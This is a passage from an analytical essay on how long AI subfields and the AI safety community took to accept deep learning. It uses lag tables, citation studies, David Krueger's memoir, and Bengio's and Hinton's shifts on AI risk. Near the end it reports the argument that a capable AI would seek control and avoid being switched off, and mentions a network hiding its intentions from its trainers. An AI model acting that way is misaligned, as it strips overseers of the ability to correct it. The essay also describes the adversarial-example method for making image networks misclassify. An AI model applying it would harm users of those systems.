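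General AI conferences seem to have accepted deep learning faster than researchers in planning and logic did. According to *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (2020), neural models were the most frequent terms in ACL papers by 2015, and "neural network" and "deep learning" were prominent at AAAI, a large general AI conference, by 2016. AAAI also publishes a lot of machine learning research, so the date when it accepted deep learning would be too early for symbolic AI.

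### What citations add about timing

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared general AI, vision, machine learning, language processing, and web search over 25 years, using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences. They didn't count how many of the papers were about deep learning, so their evidence on when each subfield accepted it is indirect.

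Li and colleagues compared how often one field cites another with the number of citations expected from the sizes of the two fields alone. Vision's citations of machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3 times the expected number, and language processing's rose from 0.6 to 1.1. General AI did not depend as much on any one field, and its ratios with the other fields mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.6. They also measured how long the most-cited fifth of papers took to reach 100 citations. Between 2010 and 2019, the average fell from 1,100 days to 400 in vision, compared with a fall from 1,100 to 800 in the five fields together.

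These results fit a history in which vision adopted deep learning early and thoroughly, language processing followed, and general AI depended on it least. But citations to machine learning include work other than deep learning, such as a paper on support vector machines cited by a vision researcher in 2008. Li and colleagues also group their papers into five-year periods, which are too long to distinguish a change in 2014 from one in 2016. Their yearly figures show the number of papers growing faster in all five fields after 2015, about a year after deep learning had become standard in vision.

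A study of a later change gives a sharper check on the date for language processing. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) studied how early one could have detected the switch from recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, to the transformer. They had a language model read thousands of abstracts from 2013 to 2022 and record whether each paper's method assumed a recurrent network. Among papers to which the question applied, the share assuming one peaked at 61% in the first quarter of 2016. Recurrent networks are only one kind of deep network, so the share for deep learning as a whole must have been above 61% in this sample.

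That agrees well with the estimate of spring 2016. If anything, it suggests a slightly earlier date, but the sample is papers about modelling sequences, posted on a site that deep learning researchers were quick to use. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) suggests a later date, since it found that language researchers' citations of papers with deep learning terms in their titles surged only after 2016. But citations lag behind use, and both results fall within the range of early 2015 to early 2017.

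### The dates and lags

The table below gives each date and its lag in years from the AlexNet result in October 2012, with a plausible range in brackets. A negative lag means the date came before that result.

| Group | Used | Standard | Expected route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | late 2011; −1.0 (−2.8 to −0.3) | early 2013; 0.3 (−0.3 to 1.2) | no separate evidence |
| Computer vision | mid-2013; 0.7 (0 to 1.2) | spring 2014; 1.5 (1.0 to 2.2) | no separate evidence |
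| Language processing | mid-2014; 1.7 (1.2 to 2.2) | spring 2016; 3.5 (2.3 to 4.3) | after mid-2013, perhaps by 2022; 0.7 to 9.7 or more |
| Symbolic AI | 2017 or later; at least 4.2 | not by June 2018; over 5.7 | not by 2018 among prominent critics; over 5 |
| Safety: people trained in machine learning | late 2016; 4.1 (2.7 to 4.7) | mid-2017; 4.7 (4.1 to 5.2) | 2017; 4.7 (2.2 to 7.2) |
| Safety: Russell and his academic allies | early 2017; 4.3 (3.7 to 5.2) | no clear date by end of 2018 | after 2019 for Russell; over 7 |
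| Safety: MIRI | mid-2016, in theory only; 3.7 | not by end of 2018; over 6.2 | 2017; 4.7 (1.0 to 6.2) |

Three of the dates for "used" are new. Deep learning's share of speech recognition research probably passed 10% soon after the Switchboard result of August 2011. Its share of vision research probably passed 10% between the 2012 ImageNet contest, which had one deep network, and the 2013 contest, which had many. The date for symbolic AI comes from Nesta's finding on the general AI category. If deep learning's share of that category was rising steadily and still averaged less than 10% over 2016 and 2017, it can't have passed 10% much before the start of 2017.

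### The safety community's excess lag

We have a date for when deep learning became standard in only one part of the safety community, the people trained in machine learning. They also have the strongest case for having accepted it promptly, so their lags are close to the shortest that anyone could claim for the whole community. Subtracting each field's lag from theirs gives the following excess lags, in years.

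| Compared with | Standard | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 4.7 − 0.3 = 4.4 (2.9 to 5.5) | 4.1 − (−1.0) = 5.1 (3.0 to 7.5) |
| Computer vision | 4.7 − 1.5 = 3.2 (1.9 to 4.2) | 4.1 − 0.7 = 3.4 (1.5 to 4.7) |
| Language processing | 4.7 − 3.5 = 1.2 (−0.2 to 2.9) | 4.1 − 1.7 = 2.4 (0.5 to 3.5) |
| Symbolic AI | 4.7 − (over 5.7) = below −1.0 | 4.1 − (at least 4.2) = −0.1 or less |

The ranges are wide because they pair the earliest plausible date for one group with the latest for the other, so the true figure is more likely to be near the middle than at either end.

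Safety's lag appears to be about three years longer than vision's. The ranges for the two groups don't overlap at either threshold, so the conclusion that safety was slower doesn't depend on exact dates. The date for vision may be too early, because it rests largely on contests in labelling and detecting objects, while the early networks for edge detection, segmentation and human poses listed in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) date from 2014 and 2015. If deep learning became standard in vision as a whole only at the end of 2015, vision's lag would be 3.2 years, and safety's would still be 1.5 years longer.

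Safety researchers trained in machine learning were close behind language-processing researchers in making deep learning standard, but further behind in starting to use it. They reached the "standard" threshold about a year later, though the range of estimates just includes a tie. They reached the lower threshold, "used", more than two years later, and the pair of dates most favorable to them still leaves a lag of half a year. Language researchers began trying neural methods in 2014 and took about two years to go from "used" to "standard". The safety researchers took less than a year, probably because most of them already knew how to train networks.

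AI safety researchers reached the 50% threshold at least a year before symbolic AI researchers, if Geffner's account of his field in 2018 was right. At the 10% threshold, the best estimate is that safety researchers were roughly level or ahead, but they could have been up to half a year behind if their date falls at the late end of its range.

MIRI's lag for "standard" was longer, at over 6.2 years. That put it more than 6.2 − 1.5 = 4.7 years behind vision and more than 6.2 − 3.5 = 2.7 years behind language processing. Neither MIRI nor symbolic AI had reached the threshold by the end of the record, so we can't tell which was slower. For "used", which counts MIRI's theoretical work on machine learning, MIRI was 3.7 − 1.7 = 2.0 years behind language processing, slightly less than the people trained in machine learning were.

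### Other starting dates

Safety's lag is still 3.2 years longer than vision's if we measure both from a date other than October 2012. Bianchini and colleagues, following an earlier history of the field, date the current wave of deep learning from about 2006. If we count from the start of that year, safety's lag grows to 11.5 years and vision's to 8.3. If we count from the Atari paper of December 2013, the lags shrink to 3.5 and 0.3 years.

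An advantage of October 2012 over the alternatives is that hardly anyone expected that month's breakthrough. In *The De-democratization of AI*, a study of how deep learning affected who publishes at AI conferences, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) treated the 2012 contest as an outside shock because researchers had not expected graphics chips to make such a difference. Consistent with this, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found that the first clear sign of the shift to deep learning in vision abstracts came at about the same time as the breakthrough, not before it.

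The results can change if each group has its own starting date. Speech, vision and language researchers each took about 1.5 years to make deep learning standard after the first strong result in their own field. Safety researchers had no contest of their own, so their starting date depends on which event we choose. If we choose the Atari system, their lag is 3.5 years and their excess lag over vision is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0 years. If we choose AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, their lag is 1.3 years and their excess lag is 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2 years, which would make them slightly faster than vision researchers.

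The AlphaGo match is hard to justify as the starting point for measuring safety research's lag. In June 2015, nine months before the match, Steinhardt was already arguing that safety researchers should begin with existing machine learning, so the evidence available by then was enough for at least one of them. He needed less evidence than most safety researchers, but the same was true in computer vision of LeCun, who had been convinced of deep learning for decades.

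### Whether the order changes for the expected route

The comparison is much less certain if accepting deep learning means expecting it to lead to human-level AI. Surveys suggest that most AI researchers had not reached this view by mid-2013 and that most language researchers may have reached it by 2022. The lag for language researchers could therefore be anywhere from 0.7 to 9.7 years, or longer if most had still not reached this view by 2022. The two safety groups with estimated dates both have a lag of 4.7 years, so they could have been as much as 4.0 years slower than language researchers, or 5.0 or more years faster.

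The lower part of that range seems more likely. Few language researchers used deep networks in 2013 or 2014, so it would be surprising if most of them already expected the method to lead to human-level AI. If a majority came to expect this only around 2020, safety researchers trained in machine learning were about three years ahead, though they were a year behind for "standard".

But this compares a few prominent people with the average member of a large field. The safety date of 2017 depends mostly on what Christiano and Amodei wrote, and it is fairer to compare them with the leaders of deep learning. By 2017 or 2018, most of those leaders expected better neural networks to close the gap to human-level AI, and some had probably expected this for much longer, so the safety researchers were no earlier than they were.

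Symbolic AI is still the slowest group to accept deep learning, or nearly the slowest, and Russell was about as slow. His view of deep learning was closer to Geffner's or Darwiche's than to that of the younger safety researchers at OpenAI.

MIRI's lag is about 4.7 years if measured by the institute's plans of 2016 to 2018. Measured by Yudkowsky's views, it could be as long as 10.5 years, counting to his TED talk of April 2023, though he may well have changed his mind long before then.

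### How much a few people can change

In the first three rows of the table, the dates for "used" and "standard" are based on shares of the work of hundreds or thousands of people. The dates in the safety rows have to be based on documents instead. A research agenda shows its writers' plans but is weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agreed.

MIRI's case shows how fragile the results are. If theory counts, the machine learning agenda briefly took up about half of the institute's research from the middle of 2016. That is a lag of 3.7 years, only 0.2 years longer than that of language processing. If a handful of the people assigned to the agenda had stayed, MIRI might have about the same lag in the table as language processing. The lag formula also assumes that a group stays above a threshold after passing it, which is reasonable for vision but evidently wasn't for MIRI.

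The row for people trained in machine learning also depends on a few individuals. Christiano wrote or co-wrote three of the main documents behind it. Without his essay on prosaic AI, the date for the expected route would depend mainly on Amodei's recollection of a 2017 internal document.

The lower threshold is also easier for a small group to reach, since one adventurous member may be enough. That should make the safety community look early, but it is still more than three years behind vision on that measure, so its small size can't explain the lag.

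## Whether AI researchers are a fair comparison for safety researchers

Safety researchers took about three years longer than vision researchers to make deep learning standard. The delay counts against them only if they had as much reason to switch and as good a chance of noticing that they should. Critics think safety researchers had more reason, because they claimed to be preparing for the future of AI. Defenders think they had less, because they worked on problems that would arise with any kind of AI.

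### Looking ahead

The safety community asked for money on the grounds that someone had to prepare for advanced AI before it existed. Bostrom worried that making a superintelligent machine do what people want would take longer than building one, according to *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of him. A vision researcher who switched to deep learning a year late lost a year of good results and could then catch up. But if making a certain kind of AI safe takes fifteen years, and safety researchers only recognise that kind as the likely one ten years before it becomes dangerous, they will finish five years too late. By this standard, safety researchers would have failed if they had only kept up with the field.

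If MIRI is right that the architecture doesn't matter, this problem disappears, because work that applies to every kind of AI can't be late to deep learning. Some safety work is that general. The Berkeley off-switch result, for example, would hold even if nobody had ever trained a deep network. But it assumes a robot that estimates how valuable its actions are to a person. A theorist can prove the result without following AI research, but someone has to look at real systems to find out whether they fit that assumption.

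Collier gives another reason for doubt. She writes that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed programmers would craft an AI by hand, and argued that its values would change as it rewrote itself. In their 2025 book, he and Soares argued that AIs will have strange values because engineers grow them by training and can't put ethics in by hand. Collier suspects that no fact about the technology could have changed the conclusion, though a defender could say that a conclusion is more robust if two such different technologies lead to it. She also points out that the most advanced systems learn human values and ways of thinking from human writing. If that remains true of more powerful systems, the danger depends on how people build them, and a group that ignored the method would have missed this.

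### Contests and careers

Vision researchers who kept using hand-designed features after 2012 lost contests and soon had trouble publishing. Safety theorists who ignored neural networks faced no comparable penalty, because questions such as how an agent should trust a smarter successor had no benchmark on which a rival could beat them. It isn't surprising that they changed more slowly.

Still, the test results were public, and safety researchers could read them as easily as anyone. They could also have drawn conclusions about general intelligence from them, as Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, did in The New Yorker. He said human-level AI is very far off if the brain is a million separate tricks that evolved one by one, but researchers might find all the mechanisms if it rests on twenty-three general ones. Computer vision had turned out not to need a million tricks.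 Mitchell said he had felt 25 years earlier that there were gaping holes in what the field knew, and that he no longer felt that way.

Mitchell's inference was reasonable, but someone who thought specialised systems were easy and general ones hard could reasonably have rejected it. People could also be impressed by recent progress without crediting deep learning. Russell told the magazine that nearly all the contemporaries he had spoken to could name advances they had not expected. His own example was a four-legged robot that regained its balance after one of its designers kicked it. That robot almost certainly relied on conventional control engineering.

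Critics can add that safety researchers had less to lose by switching to deep learning. The machine learning researchers who had recently published the most changed direction least, and MIRI's early staff had published very little. But by the end of 2014, MIRI had other commitments, including a research agenda full of logic and probability theory and donors who had paid for it, and few of its researchers knew how to train a neural network. These commitments were fairly weak. Christiano was working on mathematical logic in 2013, and by 2016 he was arguing that safety researchers should plan for large neural networks.

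### Deferring to the experts

People outside a field usually do well to believe its specialists, and before 2012 most specialists thought that neural networks didn't work, so it was sensible for a safety researcher to agree with them in 2010. But someone who defers to specialists should also change their mind when the specialists do. Deference can explain a delay as long as the specialists' own, plus some time to learn that the specialists have changed their minds. That extra time might explain a one-year gap, such as the one between safety researchers and language researchers, but hardly a three-year gap.

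Safety researchers were also selective about when to defer to AI specialists. They held to their central claim, that advanced AI could be catastrophic, even though most specialists dismissed it and journalists told the public to side with the specialists. Popular Science, for example, ran the headline *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). A reasonable defence of this selectiveness is that specialists know which methods work today but have no special knowledge of what would happen if those methods worked far better.

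But this defence applies to deep learning as well. Whether neural networks could eventually lead to human-level AI was a long-range question, and specialists were poor at much shorter forecasts. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that getting a machine to describe the content of an image would require another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system only associated objects with words and didn't understand what it saw. He may have been right, but his forecast had used a different standard.

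The leaders of deep learning would not have given safety researchers a clear signal either. In an interview, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), Bengio said that some people were grossly overestimating the progress so far. He thought that researchers would need to combine deep learning with older work on reasoning and logic to move towards true machine intelligence. A LessWrong post, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, shared his remarks. Readers who deferred to him would have accepted deep learning as useful, but would not have expected the networks of 2016 to reach human-level AI just by being made larger.

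If safety researchers did take their doubts from AI researchers, defenders can't count the two delays as separate evidence that deep learning was hard to foresee. A late group changes the odds of this as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(late if hard to foresee) / P(late if easy to foresee)

Suppose a group has an 80% chance of being late if the change was hard to foresee and a 40% chance if it was easy. One late group doubles the odds that the change was hard to foresee, so someone who began at 50% should move to about 67%. A second group that was late for its own reasons doubles the odds again, raising the probability to 80%. But if the second group copied the first, the probability stays at 67%.

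Safety researchers probably took some of their doubts about neural networks from AI researchers and formed others themselves. When Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that neural networks had failed for thirty years, he was repeating what most specialists thought. His objection that nobody understood how the networks worked was more his own, but it was about whether people should use them, not whether they would succeed.

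### What safety researchers could have studied by 2015

Another defence is that nobody can make a system safe before it exists. Deep learning researchers believed this too. Bengio recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that human-level AI once seemed so far away that he and others imagined it would be quite different from existing methods. Designing safety mechanisms for it therefore seemed difficult.

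Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer, are a good test of this defence. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, mostly at Google and New York University, showed that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make image networks mislabel pictures. One network labelled an altered school bus an ostrich. Other networks, including some trained on different data, often mislabelled the same altered images.

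A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a quick way to produce such images. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. Their method leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture x to increase the error:

altered picture = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to x)

Each input number moves up or down by the same tiny amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. Each change is invisible on its own, but the effects add up. If a single unit has 150,528 inputs, one for each of three colours at every pixel of a 224 by 224 picture, and every weight has a size of 0.01, then moving each input by ε = 0.007 in the direction that increases the unit's sum raises that sum by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically change the sum by only about 0.03. In the best-known example,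 a network was 58% confident that a picture showed a panda, and after a change of 0.007 it was 99% confident that it showed a gibbon.

Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that a category learned from examples could differ from the one the designers intended. The networks' errors on altered images were a real case of this, which their high test scores had hidden. The problem was also easy to study. By 2014 anyone could download a trained image network for free, and altering a picture took one gradient calculation instead of days of training. Researchers could also try remedies. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a digit-reading network on both altered and ordinary images, which cut its error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

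So safety researchers could have studied at least one relevant failure of deep networks by early 2014. Deep learning researchers did the first work on it, rather than researchers from MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute.

It is less clear how much safety researchers would have gained by joining in. They worried most about systems that pursue goals and resist correction, and an image classifier does neither. Adversarial examples also proved very hard to defend against. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and completely broke six of them. But a hard problem is a reason to start early, particularly for people who think they may run out of time. Safety researchers had a much better reason for not experimenting on dangers that need a more capable system. Nobody in 2014 could experiment on a network that followed spoken instructions, let alone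 one that hid its intentions from the people training it.

### Krueger's change of mind

David Krueger, the AI safety researcher who heard in 2009 that neural networks didn't work, believed it for three years. In late 2012 he had signed up for about a dozen free online courses and was considering graduate school in seven subjects, including physics and philosophy. He started with Geoffrey Hinton's course on neural networks, without knowing who Hinton was. In his 2026 memoir, he writes that he felt as if someone had lied to him, though he knew nobody had.

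The AlexNet result impressed Krueger, but a network that wrote text one character at a time impressed him more. The text rambled and made little sense, but the network invented words that looked plausible, which he saw as a kind of creativity.

The course also gave him reasons to think the success would spread. One was that deep networks use distributed representations, with a neuron for each attribute instead of one for each combination, so twenty yes-or-no attributes need only twenty neurons rather than about a million. Another was that a network with many layers can build its representation of an object out of simpler features such as edges, and can learn all these features from data even when nobody knows how to program them. Krueger had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Now he thought a couple of decades was more likely, and within an afternoon he had decided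 to join a deep learning group.

Krueger's story weakens the excuse of deference for the years after 2012. He had no inside knowledge, and what changed his mind was free online. But he was new to the field, with no research programme to abandon and no published opinions to take back, so he is a better comparison for the people who joined the safety community after 2012 than for Yudkowsky. He may also have been less certain at the time than the story suggests. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had realised in 2012 that deep learning "might" produce superintelligent AI within a few decades, which is a good reason to study it but a weaker claim than that it was the most likely route.

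In 2013 Krueger joined Bengio's group in Montreal. One evening over drinks, a colleague asked what would happen after AI surpassed people. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. They seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

The subject became harder to avoid after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Krueger remembers Bengio saying that people worried because they read too much science fiction, and that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. When Bengio sent the group an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 open letter, Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion had 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

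Russell had spoken publicly about the danger since 2013, but the people around Krueger dismissed him as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI". By about 2016 they had become more polite. Strangers at conferences would tell Krueger that his work on preventing human extinction was cool, and then describe their own work on something like computer vision.

### What one memoir can show

Krueger's experience is enough to show that a person who worried about AI could recognise the importance of deep learning in 2012 without any training in it. It can't show how many others did, or whether most people who watched Hinton's lectures drew the same conclusion. Viewers who went into economics have had no reason to write about the lectures.

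Krueger may also misremember events, some of which date from as long ago as 2007. The critic who commented on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* misremembered important details of exchanges with Yudkowsky that were less than ten years old. Krueger made at least one mistake, since he implied in the first part of his memoir that Russell began speaking out after *Superintelligence*, and corrected this in the second. He also now campaigns for governments to slow or pause AI development, and the case for outside control is stronger if researchers ignored the danger. He told the parliamentary committee that the risk of extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. This is hard to reconcile with the polite strangers of 2016, though people may well be polite to a student and still think that his topic is bad for a career.

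Other evidence supports his main point, though. He reproduces the long email he sent to Bengio's group, which is better evidence than a recollection. In the interview with Knight, published in January 2016, Bengio said that people were connecting impressive demonstrations with "all the science fiction we've seen". Bengio has since confirmed that he played down the danger for years, and he had no obvious reason to make that up.

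### When Bengio and Hinton took the risk seriously

Deep learning researchers knew by 2012 that their method worked, but most of them took far longer to consider that it could be dangerous, just as safety researchers were late to accept deep learning. In both cases, the date depends on what counts as acceptance.

Bengio accepted quite early that AI safety was a legitimate subject. By Krueger's account, Bengio soon moved from calling the concerns nonsense to calling them valid but not urgent. He told Knight that people should "absolutely" discuss the long-term consequences of AI, though he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. He didn't think an AI could improve itself beyond human control, because machine learning was slow and needed millions of examples. In 2019 he read Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication. He writes in his 2023 essay that he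 understood the argument but still believed AI research was on a good course.

He changed course only after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. At first he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed, and during the winter and spring of 2023 he came to think that his research might be doing harm. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now gave 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* gives the same dates.

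Hinton had been more pessimistic all along. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, with the writer from The New Yorker listening, he told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The writer then asked whether people could control such an AI, and Hinton replied that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

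Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI (CBS News, *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*, 2023). Later that year, in the WNYC Studios radio interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he called himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks". He had recently concluded that digital intelligences might already be as good as people, partly because of how they share what they learn. Ten thousand copies of a network can each study different data and then pool what they learned by exchanging changes to their weights, while people have to explain things in words.

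Hinton's argument for the danger was not new. A system with a goal will set itself subgoals, as someone travelling to another country first has to get to an airport. Gaining more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system is likely to seek it and to stop people from interfering. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton was still making this case in September 2026. But the list of research priorities that accompanied the open letter of January 2015 already included the point that a system pursuing a task would have a natural reason to avoid being switched off, and Krueger had quoted that passage to Bengio's group. Hinton changed his mind mainly because he came to expect such systems sooner.

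Both men changed what they did about the risk a little under nine years after *Superintelligence* was published in July 2014, and about half a year after ChatGPT was released. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, an open letter to researchers at AI companies, Bengio (2026) admits to years of "motivated reasoning" that let him keep doing the work he loved. He doesn't defend himself by saying that nobody had good evidence before ChatGPT, as others might.

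Nine years is much longer than the safety community's 4.7, but the two figures measure different things. A contest had shown by 2012 that deep networks worked, whereas experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, an interview by Alpañés (2026), Hinton says he is not a doomer and puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 1%. One person could take a 1% risk seriously while another could decide to work on a different problem. Bengio and Hinton were late by their own later standards, but that doesn't mean every colleague who still disagrees with them is late too.

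Deep learning researchers may have been slow to take warnings about AI seriously partly because the safety community was slow to accept deep learning. If more of the people giving those warnings had been training neural networks by 2014, deep learning researchers would have found it harder to dismiss them as old-fashioned and might have listened sooner. But Krueger was training neural networks in Bengio's own group, and he could not persuade Bengio to change course before ChatGPT came out.
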